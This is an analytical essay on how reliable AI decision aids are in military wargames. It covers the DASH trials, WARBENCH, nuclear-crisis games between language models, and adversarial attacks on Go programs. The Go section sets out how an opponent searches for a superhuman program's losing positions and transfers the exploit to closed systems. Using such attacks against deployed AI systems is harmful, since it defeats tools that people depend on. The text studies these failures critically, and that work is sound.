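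Language models make different mistakes from Go programs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested six of them on 500 chess positions without pawns, each shown both as it stood and with the board rotated by 180 degrees, which does not change who is winning. The best model's two evaluations were within three pawns' worth of each other for only 10.6 per cent of the positions. These models did not learn chess by self-play, so changing the training method does not by itself remove such gaps. The models did not face an opponent in the test, and newer ones may do better.

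Programs like KataGo are usually designed for an environment that stays as it was in training. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, found that simple modifications to the AlphaZero method improved performance considerably when the environment changed, even with little time for search. This is encouraging for decision aids used in changed conditions, but a changed environment is an easier test than an opponent looking for the positions a program handles worst.

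### Whether an enemy could find such weaknesses

The Go experiments show that a program can be far better than any human on average and still lose almost every time in some positions reachable by legal play, and that an opponent can find those positions by systematic search. They do not measure how often this would happen in war. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network as often as they liked, and their adversarial program played against an unchanging copy. An enemy would normally have no copy of a classified decision aid and would see only some of the actions that followed its advice. Battles are also too few for trial and error, and a commander may reject a bad recommendation.

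An attacker does not always need access to the target system. Wang and colleagues tried their adversary on two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. People adapted the method more successfully. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it was using 100,000 visits per move, and other players used the weakness, learned from an open program, to beat FineArt, whose code is not public.

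The strength of this reply depends on how similar the systems are. The Go programs all play the same game under essentially the same rules, and they learned in much the same way. In the island landing, Red might build its own planning aid, search for an arrangement of decoys that defeats it, and hope that Blue's aid has the same fault. That is plausible if both sides use similar simulators and training methods, but we can't estimate the chance of success from the Go results. Nobody in these studies tried to transfer an attack between military aids.

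Blue's developers, unlike Red, have the access needed to train adversaries against their own aid before it enters service. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took little effort compared with finding one. Ordinary use is a poor substitute for this search. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and studied its advice, yet Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the ring weakness before their adversary found it.

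## The US Air Force's DASH experiments, 2025–2026

The strongest published evidence in favour of decision aids comes from a series of US Air Force trials in Las Vegas, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Military crews worked on simulated battle problems both by their usual methods and with software that teams of programmers wrote during the trial. Neither the TigerClaw nor the Go experiments tested a tool with the crews who would use it. In the best-known DASH result, the Air Force judged 97 per cent of one tool's plans viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

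### Fifty-two decisions

The trials follow the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, a model of command that the Air Force began to develop in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command and control into 52 decisions and lists the information each one needs. Thirteen belong to battle management, the work of directing aircraft, sensors and weapons during a fight. Each of the first three DASH trials focused on one of these thirteen. In "perceive actionable entity", a crew determines what it is able and permitted to do about an object, which might be to attack, rescue or resupply it. In "match effectors", the crew picks the best weapon system for the job. In "generate battle courses of action", it adds the rest of the plan, such as refuelling, jamming, routes and timing.

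The Air Force hopes eventually to have a separate small program, called a microservice, for each decision. Brig. Gen. Daniel Clayton, who then led the team responsible for the model, argued in the Mitchell Institute's *Fireside Chat* (2024) that even if commanders had to make tens of thousands of planning and battle management decisions in the first 12 hours of a war in the Pacific, all of them would fit into 25 types.

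He may well be right about the decisions, but having a short list of them doesn't reduce the number of things they concern. In the island landing, the program would handle the moored barges under "perceive actionable entity", like any other object. It would still need to know that civilians were on board and that this limits what Blue may do.

### How a trial runs

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the two phases of the first trial. Battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their existing tools, which gave the Air Force a baseline. Programmers then had up to two weeks to write new software. They watched the battle managers at work, asked what codenames and chat messages meant, and tried out early versions in practice battles. Finally, the battle managers used the new software in "similar but not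 identical scenarios". In the second trial, the practice battles lasted 45 minutes, and programmers often sat beside the battle managers.

The companies also knew in advance which decision they would work on. *DAF Issues RFP for Human-Machine Teaming Decision Advantage Sprint* (Jamison, 2025) reported in May, two months before that trial, that the Air Force was inviting proposals for "match effectors". Such notice is normal in procurement and helped the companies write useful software, but it also means the tools were built for the kind of problem on which the Air Force then scored them.

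The Air Force judged the plans itself. The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts the trials, writes the scenarios, enters its own team of programmers and analyses the results. A human-performance unit of the Air Force's research laboratory measures the crews' performance and workload. Neither Henley nor the reporters covering the trials define "viable" or "tactically valid", or say whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software.

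The squadron's officers do not present DASH as a test of reliability. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, the squadron's commander, Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, says the aim is to show that a process is better, not that one vendor is better than another. His director of operations, Lt. Col. Wesley Schultz, contrasts DASH with a test, which people expect to pass. The Air Force uses the findings to write requirements for software it might buy later. That is a sensible goal for a two-week trial, and a more modest one than showing that a tool can be trusted in battle.

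The order of the runs is another weakness. If the same crews always fight without the tools first, they have had more practice by the time they use the tools, and some of the improvement may come from that practice.

### DASH-1 and DASH-2

The first trial, in April 2025, tested "perceive actionable entity" and involved American and Canadian crews, four companies and the squadron's own programmers. Col. Christopher Cannon, who had by then taken over Clayton's team, said that crews with the tools reached decisions in a seventh of the time on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error", which Cannon called not bad for a week of coding.

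DASH-2, in July 2025, moved on to "match effectors". Six companies and the squadron's team took part. The software took a request and returned a ranked list of weapons that could meet it, often with reasons. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, by a reporter who watched part of the trial, describes a generic battle between Red and Blue that also involved Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons.

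In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team, says that the tools generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff needed about 16 minutes for three. That makes the tools about 400 times as fast per plan. Col. John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure of 16 times as fast. Neither officer explains the difference, which may depend on whether the measured time includes the time people spent choosing. Claude called the outputs courses of action, but the trial covered only matching weapons to targets, which is one part of a complete plan.

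The accounts of accuracy also differ. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley says the software's accuracy is on par with people's. Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, is a tool that proposes an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor.

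Both statements can be true, because the people made mistakes as well. But Henley reports that the machines generated 30 times as many options as people did, so if their error rates were equal, the crew had 30 times as many bad machine options to weed out. Ranking helps, since a busy operator will look mainly at the top of the list. The most important figure is therefore how often the first few recommendations were sound, which the Air Force has not released.

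Subtle errors are also harder to catch than absurd ones, as Breaking Defense points out, and checking for them takes expertise that some crews did not have. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons. An operator in his position could easily miss a poor choice of naval missile. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes such oversights more likely.

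Finney has said that some of the errors arose because the Air Force had not given the software any variables for weather, which a person would consider automatically. Weather mattered to the result, but the tools went on producing recommendations without it. Another participant, Capt. Steven Mohan, said that the tools sometimes failed to recognise a particular message. Both are small, real examples of what the barges represent in the island landing. Nobody planned them as tests, and they are among the more useful findings from the trials.

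### Six thousand solutions to twenty problems

In one hour of DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. That total is good evidence that the tools are fast and search widely, but much weaker evidence that they are reliable, because solutions to the same problem depend on the same inputs and assumptions. If a tool ignores cloud, for example, every infrared weapon it proposes for a target under cloud is likely to be a bad choice, whether it proposes one or 200.

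DASH-2 shows how errors can cluster. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. If so, one fault caused over two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations.

Statisticians have a standard correction for clustered data. Suppose a tool answers k problems with m solutions each, and let ρ be the correlation between the success of one solution and that of another to the same problem. For estimating the tool's success rate, the solutions are worth only as much as

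n = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 problems and 300 solutions to each, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent solutions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 |

Generating still more solutions to the same problems barely increases n, which cannot exceed 200 if ρ is 0.1. Doubling the number of problems doubles n. The published results do not include enough information to calculate ρ, but a single fault caused most of one tool's errors, which suggests that ρ was not close to zero.

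The 20 problems shared a scenario, a set of forces and a data format, so a fault in how a tool reads the data could affect all of them. Even if the problems were fully independent, a tool with a perfect score on all 20 could still have a sizeable failure rate.

### DASH-3

In the third trial, in September 2025, the task was to produce courses of action for battle. British crews joined the Americans and Canadians, and seven teams of programmers again took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software could produce a plan in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans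 met the same standard.

The comparison is between the best of seven tools and the human crews as a whole. Picking the winner after the event flatters it, because the highest of several scores usually owes something to luck. Suppose all seven tools were equally good, with a true success rate of 85 per cent, and each produced one plan for each of 20 independent problems. The chance that at least one of them would get 19 or 20 right is

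1 − (1 − 0.176)⁷ ≈ 0.74,

where 0.176 is the chance for a single tool. The Air Force has not said how many problems DASH-3 contained or how the other six tools scored, so nobody outside can make the correction properly. Luck of this sort cannot explain the whole gap, though. A tool that was really no better than the crews, at 48 per cent, would have almost no chance of such a score even on 20 problems. The winning tool was clearly better than those crews at those problems.

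In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund explained why the AI tools did better than the human crews. He said the organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most crew members were used to air operations, and one junior airman had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Crews and companies received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. People forgot or misremembered some of it in the rush.

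The company whose tool scored 97 per cent had prepared the briefing for its software by adjusting every spreadsheet, putting all the data into a consistent form and translating the written passages. So part of the tool's score reflects skilled human work on a known set of documents. A wartime staff could do the same for weapons data that change slowly, but could hardly do it for a report that arrives during the battle.

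Henley also reports that Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce. This is encouraging, but a plan can be wrong even if nothing in it is invented, as a plan to use the infrared weapon in cloud would have been. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager in the trial, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", a good start that a person would need to finish. The 97 per cent score covers only the software's recommendations. For an aid of this kind, the most useful figures would be how long a crew and its tool together take to produce a finished plan, and how often that plan is viable.

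### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in one trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that members of the Space Force joined the crews for the first time. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons, and a third built the plan around them. Different companies wrote the tools, and software from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between them.

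Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tools they could do five or six in that time. Henley gives no accuracy figure. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund says only that the analysis was ongoing and that early trends resembled the previous results.

An accuracy figure would be especially useful here because errors can build up when tools are used in a chain. If three tools were each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right in about 73 per cent of cases (0.9³). A human check between steps would catch some errors but slow the process.

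MASH also had the crews work more closely with the programmers. The crews acted as "expert evaluators", looking for faults in the software's reasoning and reporting them to the programmers, who sat directly behind them. Henley reports a marked rise in the number and quality of plans in the second week. Such close feedback is a good way to improve software, but it makes the results a less reliable guide to how the software would do elsewhere, because the programmers were correcting their tools to satisfy the same experts on the same kind of problem.

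The Air Force reported another DASH in September 2026, in which a Space Force officer led the crew. Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the laboratory's software assessed each run as it happened, so crews and companies could immediately see how the tools affected their decisions. Schultz, who now commands the squadron, said the scenarios included mid-battle changes to the rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may fire. Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley again reports no accuracy figures, which would be harder to produce for such problems because experts may disagree about whether a plan is viable.

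### Whether any trial held a surprise for the developers

A change in the rules of engagement seems to be the closest any of these trials came to a planned surprise. A tool with the old rules written into its code would then recommend strikes that were no longer allowed. Henley does not say whether the companies knew such changes were coming, or how their tools performed after them. The practice battles in the 2025 trials sometimes contained what DefenseScoop calls "unanticipated variables", but these came up while the companies were still writing code, so the companies could adjust their tools before the final runs.

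No published account describes evaluators testing a finished tool on a kind of situation its developers could not have prepared for, and scoring those results separately. The squadron could run such a test fairly cheaply. It would need a second group of scenario writers who had no contact with the companies, and a date after which nobody could change the code.

The DASH-3 simulation still did not include weather, which had already caused errors. The organisers introduced it by hand through white carding, in which a person announces an event such as a closed airfield or a delay. Ohlund acknowledged the limitation and said his team was committed to including weather data in later models.

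The fog of war, a commander's uncertainty about what is happening, is harder to add. In November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said that it "is not something we really know how to incorporate" in wargames, even on the American side (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He was talking about Air Force wargames in general, but the DASH-3 result depends heavily on information that was complete and tidy by the time the winning tool received it.

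The tools also probably did not learn from wargame data in the sense of the first section. The Air Force kept the companies' names secret, and the published accounts give few technical details. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the DASH-1 tools as agents, programs that carry out tasks without waiting for a prompt. Ohlund's remarks about hallucinations suggest that some later tools used language models. None of the accounts mentions a model trained on logs of earlier wargames or by trial and error in a simulator, and two weeks with a handful of practice battles would have left little time for either.

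The wargames shaped the tools mainly through the programmers, who watched the crews, saw what went wrong and rewrote the code. The tools can still fit the practice battles too closely, because people only write rules for situations they have seen or thought of. DASH is therefore evidence about aids that teams develop and score in wargames, and it only indirectly supports a policy trained in a simulator, like the TigerClaw commanders. The DASH tools have more in common with COA-GPT, which also received its facts in a prepared description.

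### People as the standard of comparison

Defenders of these aids can fairly reply that commanders should compare them with human planners, who also make mistakes. More than half of the human plans in DASH-3 were not viable. The conditions of the trial were not simply unfair, because crews in a real war also face unfamiliar problems under pressure. The tools also gave crews more options. Mucheberger said that if he needed to investigate something, he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft, when a satellite might do the job without endangering anyone.

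This is a strong argument for using software to remember and combine information a staff already has, but it does not extend to information nobody has supplied. The problems in DASH-3 were new to the crews, and Breaking Defense concludes that software can take in masses of novel information "unfazed". But only the content was new to the winning tool, which received it in a briefing, in a form the company had adapted to its software. The barges off the island would be different because no spreadsheet would have a row for them. The crews did worse at recalling missile statistics, but they might do better with the barges because they know what a barge is and why people might be on it. A tool built on a language model might also have that knowledge, and DASH has not tested whether the crews would do better.

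The companies also had up to two weeks to build a method for one type of decision, while the crews had the briefing and an hour to solve the problems. A human team that had spent two weeks working out checklists and tables for the same type of problem would be a more demanding comparison. If such a team reached 80 or 90 per cent, much of the companies' advantage would come from preparation, and the Air Force could get some of it through training.

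Claude expects longer development to remove many of the errors. He told Breaking Defense that two weeks left no time for "all the checks and balances" and that a tool for real use would take longer to write. The estimated jump from 70 to more than 90 per cent after one fix makes this believable. Ohlund said that none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use. With more time, developers would add weather, missing message types and whatever else experienced operators notice in the output. Operators can notice only the faults that their scenarios expose, so the gain also depends on how varied those scenarios are.

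## Language models in wargames: missing information and changed rules

In DASH-3, the winning tool received complete information in a consistent format. Other researchers have given language models incomplete or contradictory briefings, or changed the rules of the game to see how the models' behaviour changed. They used the games only to test the models, and the results show how far good behaviour in one game carries over to another. This matters because armed forces already use such models as advisers. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London says that chatbots already advise human strategists, although "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos".

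### Hiding and contradicting information

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 136 test scenarios in *WARBENCH* from real conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places, narrowed large wars to single engagements, and discarded any scenario that a model seemed to remember from its training data. In each scenario, the model commands one side and must produce a detailed course of action. The nine models tested ranged from leading commercial ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to three that can run on a laptop.

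A plan could earn up to 3 points for its choice of targets, 3 for its allocation of forces, 2 for timing and 2 for protecting friendly troops. Dividing the total by 10 gives a decision-quality score between 0 and 1.

Even with the full briefing, scores varied with the type of war and the terrain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.93 in wars between states and 0.75 in "hybrid" conflicts. It scored 0.94 in open country or desert and 0.80 in cities. All nine models did best in the same settings. Li and colleagues suspect that the models' training texts contain far more about conventional wars between states than about insurgencies. That would be a case of distribution shift, but outsiders would struggle to confirm it without access to the training data.

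The researchers then deleted 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the sentences in each briefing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with nothing missing, 0.82 with 20 per cent missing, 0.74 with 40 per cent and 0.52 with 60 per cent. The steep drop is therefore between 40 and 60 per cent, although the researchers describe a collapse at 40 per cent in their conclusion.

Contradictory reports lowered performance more than missing information did. In a separate test, Li and colleagues replaced facts in the briefing with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. With 40 per cent of the facts affected, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48, lower than its score with 60 per cent of the briefing missing. The models tended to pick one version of events arbitrarily and ignore the others.

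When more than 40 per cent of the briefing was missing, the models usually relied on whatever simple figures remained instead of becoming more cautious or asking for clarification. If the sentences about terrain and nearby civilians were missing but the troop numbers were still there, a model would often compare only those numbers. The resulting plan was still worded confidently and looked complete, so a commander could not tell from its tone that the model had ignored most of what normally decides a battle.

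Models also made serious mistakes when given the full briefing. In one scenario, government troops must reopen a supply route past a six-storey building held by rebels. A crowded maternity hospital shares a courtyard with the building, and a dust storm has cut visibility. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 identified the hospital as protected and ruled out tank fire at the building. But it also assigned snipers to shoot at fuel cans on rebel vehicles, some of which, according to Li and colleagues, stood in the shared courtyard. Its deception plan relied on the rebels fearing a helicopter attack, although the model had noted that the storm grounded the helicopters.

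An aid could mishandle the barges moored off the island in the same way, so an officer has to check the orders as well as the explanation that comes with them.

The laptop models did much worse. They scored between 0.17 and 0.22 with a full briefing and complied with the laws of war in only 31 to 38.5 per cent of the decisions where those laws applied. Compressing them to run faster made both results worse, with one model's compliance falling from 31 to 7.5 per cent. If a unit lost its connection to a data centre and had to fall back on a small local model, the large model's test results would be a poor guide to how the small one would perform.

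Commercial models can also refuse to answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18.4 per cent of the scenarios. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict. None of the nine models refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. An armed force might obtain a version without these restrictions, but would have to test it separately.

### How much weight the WARBENCH scores can bear

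Part of the fall in quality was unavoidable. The scoring gives points for identifying all the priority targets, and a human officer could not identify a target either if its description had been removed. Li and colleagues did not give the shortened briefings to human planners, so their results do not separate poor reasoning from lack of information. The prompt also asks for a detailed plan, and the scoring gives no points for asking a question, so a model that asked for more reconnaissance instead would probably have scored badly. The reliance on troop counts is more worrying than the lower scores, but the evidence for it is the researchers' reading of the answers, and they do not report how often it happened.

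Three of the nine language models tested also scored the plans, using checklists, and the final quality score was the average of their marks. A model may give higher marks to plans that resemble its own, which makes the ranking of the models uncertain. This bias is less likely to distort the fall in one model's score as its briefing shrinks, because the same judges marked every version.

Li and colleagues compared model judges with human experts on 27 scenarios. With a checklist, the judges agreed with the experts 89 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71 per cent without one. The comparison covered only whether a plan broke the law. The paper reports no similar check of the tactical scores by experienced officers, and the experts who designed the checklists specialised in military law.

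The models tested are also no longer the newest, and newer ones may cope better with missing information. Li and colleagues date their tests to January and February 2026, which is odd for GPT-5.4, since OpenAI released it in March. Letting five of the models reason at length before answering raised decision quality by an average of just 0.02, but the researchers report this result only for complete briefings.

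The study is good evidence that a high score on a full briefing does not carry over to an incomplete one, but it does not give commanders a safe limit of 40 per cent. Li and colleagues deleted sentences at random, whereas an enemy tries to hide the facts that matter most, and losing one of them could do more harm than losing half the others.

### Nuclear crises between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, changed the conditions of the game rather than the amount of information. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided.

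The models chose from a fixed list of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see. Nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, starts at 125. The use of tactical nuclear weapons starts at 450, threats of strategic nuclear strikes start at 850, and all-out strategic war is 1,000.

Accounts of the study use 95 per cent for two different results. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to the signalling. Strategic threats occurred in 76 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing.

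Twelve of the games had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in these games:

| | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Claude's wins against GPT-5.2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

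Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have judged it restrained, perhaps too restrained to be useful. Those results were a poor guide to its behavior with deadlines. The deadlines may not be the only reason for the difference, because they came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

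The models had the same difficulty predicting each other. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and often did less than it had announced. Gemini noted this pattern and predicted a large conventional attack on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. An aid that forecasts an enemy's next move from earlier ones could fail in the same way when the enemy runs out of time.

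A rule in the simulation then turned the campaign into all-out war. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. Players reached all-out strategic war three times in the tournament, twice because of this rule and once because Gemini chose it. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the rule's design and interpretation. The objection matters when using the results to judge the models, because Payne explains the cause of the two accidental wars but still includes them in his totals. Accidents may also have pushed some games over the tactical threshold.

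### Whether the model or the game causes escalation

Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarises an earlier experiment in which all five language models escalated in hard-to-predict patterns. League and Dawson expected the same from their game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis. The game led to nuclear use only when Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

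League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than from anything in the models. Their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, and they do not know which mattered. Players began without set goals, and they could propose any move instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson also ran each version only a few times, which is weak evidence even about a single version. If a game led to nuclear use half the time, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three runs all avoided it.

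Payne's games contain evidence for both explanations. His scenario texts pushed players to act. One included the line "this opportunity may not come again" for the rising power, and Claude cited it as a reason to press its advantage. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini often cited its reputation for unpredictability as a reason for its moves. But models behaved differently in the same scenario. In a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond signalling.

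The two explanations are compatible. An objective may lead to nuclear use only in models that already treat nuclear weapons as an ordinary means of achieving it. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to give several models the same objectives and rules, vary one of these at a time, and run each combination many times. Human players would have to play the same versions too. Many runs of one model cannot replace this comparison. League and Dawson compare such repetition to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale, which produces readings that agree closely but are all wrong.

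An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), did compare models with people. In it, 107 national security experts in 21 teams played a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, in which an American AI-enabled weapon misfires and kills Chinese sailors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8.

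The models still differed from the experts in important ways. In the first move, GPT-3.5 was more willing than the experts to let the new weapon fire automatically. But the models were not more aggressive overall. When they had to write out a discussion among the team members, their score on a general measure of aggressiveness rose closer to the human level. That measure is crude because it counts defending and gathering intelligence as aggressive acts.

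Lamparth and colleagues also found that instructions affected a model's choices in a way that fits League and Dawson's suggestion. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of every hundred when its instructions included the president's three priorities than when they didn't. The priorities were first to protect American service members, then to limit damage to the carrier group, and last to avoid escalation.

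By contrast, the models did not respond to descriptions of the people they were simulating. A team of "strict pacifists" made much the same choices as a team of "aggressive sociopaths". The simulated members rarely disagreed, even when told to discuss the problem, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". A commander who asks such a model to represent several dissenting advisers may therefore get the same opinion from all of them. Both models are now old, and the researchers expected better ones to produce better discussions.

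In a larger test of how stable models' answers are, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 short scenarios on nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. They chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Three models did so more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible.

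Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the options each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. An officer who asks such a model once gets one recommendation and no sign that asking again might produce a different one. Asking several times would at least show where the model is inconsistent, although five identical answers could still all be wrong.

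These rates also help explain Payne's very high figures, which count whole games. If a model picks a nuclear option with probability r at each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one appears in n decisions is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both sides. Even at the lowest rate Jensen and colleagues measured, 8 per cent, P is about 92 per cent. Nuclear attacks were much rarer in their test, at most 1.9 per cent of answers for any model, which would give a P of about 45 per cent. This is only a rough comparison, because decisions in a real game influence one another. It suggests that the length of the games accounts for much of the signalling, but not for the frequent use of tactical weapons.

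### Evidence about models or evidence about war

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models produce data about the models but little evidence of how people would fight a war. In their view, wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, and the players' reasons are often more valuable than their moves.

Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the escalation, though they present it as plausible rather than proven. The published literature on nuclear strategy deals mainly with threats, resolve and coercion, and much less with how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely appear in the texts that models learn from. If this explanation is right, the training data contain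 many examples of escalation and few of backing down, a gap much like those in self-play Go.

League and Dawson agree that such games tell us more about models than about people. They still consider machine decisions worth studying, because future decisions may come from people and AI working together. Theirs is the stronger position for someone deciding whether to trust an aid, since that person needs to know how the model behaves. But the test must resemble the aid's actual job. Payne's models acted as heads of state with full authority, whereas an aid answers questions from a staff that can reject its advice. A test of an aid would have to record what the staff did with the advice, which none of these studies did.

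### Reports from professional wargames

Professional wargamers found simpler problems in Frontlines of Rasputitsa, a pilot game held by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway on 28 November 2025. In the first phase, AI played the whole game without people. According to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), it produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In the second phase, it worked with human players and taught the rules well but applied them less accurately.

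For the third phase, the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI then followed them much better. COA-GPT had a similar advantage because it could issue only two kinds of command. Structuring the rules is less helpful in a battle than in a game, where the rules are already written down, because part of the staff's work in a battle is to decide which rules apply. The centre has described the kind of mistake the AI made but has published no error rates, so it is unclear how common the mistake was.

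AI can do better when its task is less demanding. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which people from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI. The AI opposed them effectively from turn to turn and put real pressure on them. However, commanders rely on decision aids to be right, and an opponent in a training game can be useful without meeting that standard.

At Global 21, the Naval War College's largest wargame, analysts used AI to make sense of the game while it was under way. They fed its records into several language models and MAGE, a system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute. They kept the AI's findings separate from the human analysts' and compared the two afterwards. Compton and colleagues report that the tools could be very good at describing the game but were unreliable at judging what mattered in it.

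A ship's loss may seem unimportant but leave a gap that decides the battle several turns later. To notice this, an analyst has to connect events from different places and times. The tools often recorded an event without identifying its consequences, so they had trouble separating the few decisive events from thousands of routine ones. Even when each summary was accurate, the summaries together could give a false picture of the game.

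The records were part of the problem. Several adjudicators might describe the same engagement but refer to the same ship differently, using its name, its hull number or a three-letter code. Information about one decision could be spread over a slide, a spreadsheet and someone's notes. Human analysts filled the gaps with what they knew about the scenario and the people who wrote the notes. In DASH-3, a company had done much of this sorting before its software received the briefing, which may help explain why the same kind of technology looked much more capable there.

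Compton and colleagues recommend one identifier for every unit and a time-stamped record of each decision, with the reasons for it and its outcome. They limit their finding to the tools they had on a secure network and to data in the form the game produced. Better records would help human analysts too, and would allow a fairer test of future tools. In a battle, a staff could require its own units to report this way, but it would still have to deal with intercepted messages, civilians' accounts and sightings of objects that have no identifier.

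## Real-world data outside the tests: a target recogniser and a false report on a Chinese ship

The two main cases are a program that recognises missiles in sensor data and a chatbot that an intelligence analyst used during the Iran war. There is no public report that either was trained on wargames. They are still relevant because an aid trained on a game must also go from limited inputs to data that nobody has limited in advance.

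### Missiles seen from a different angle

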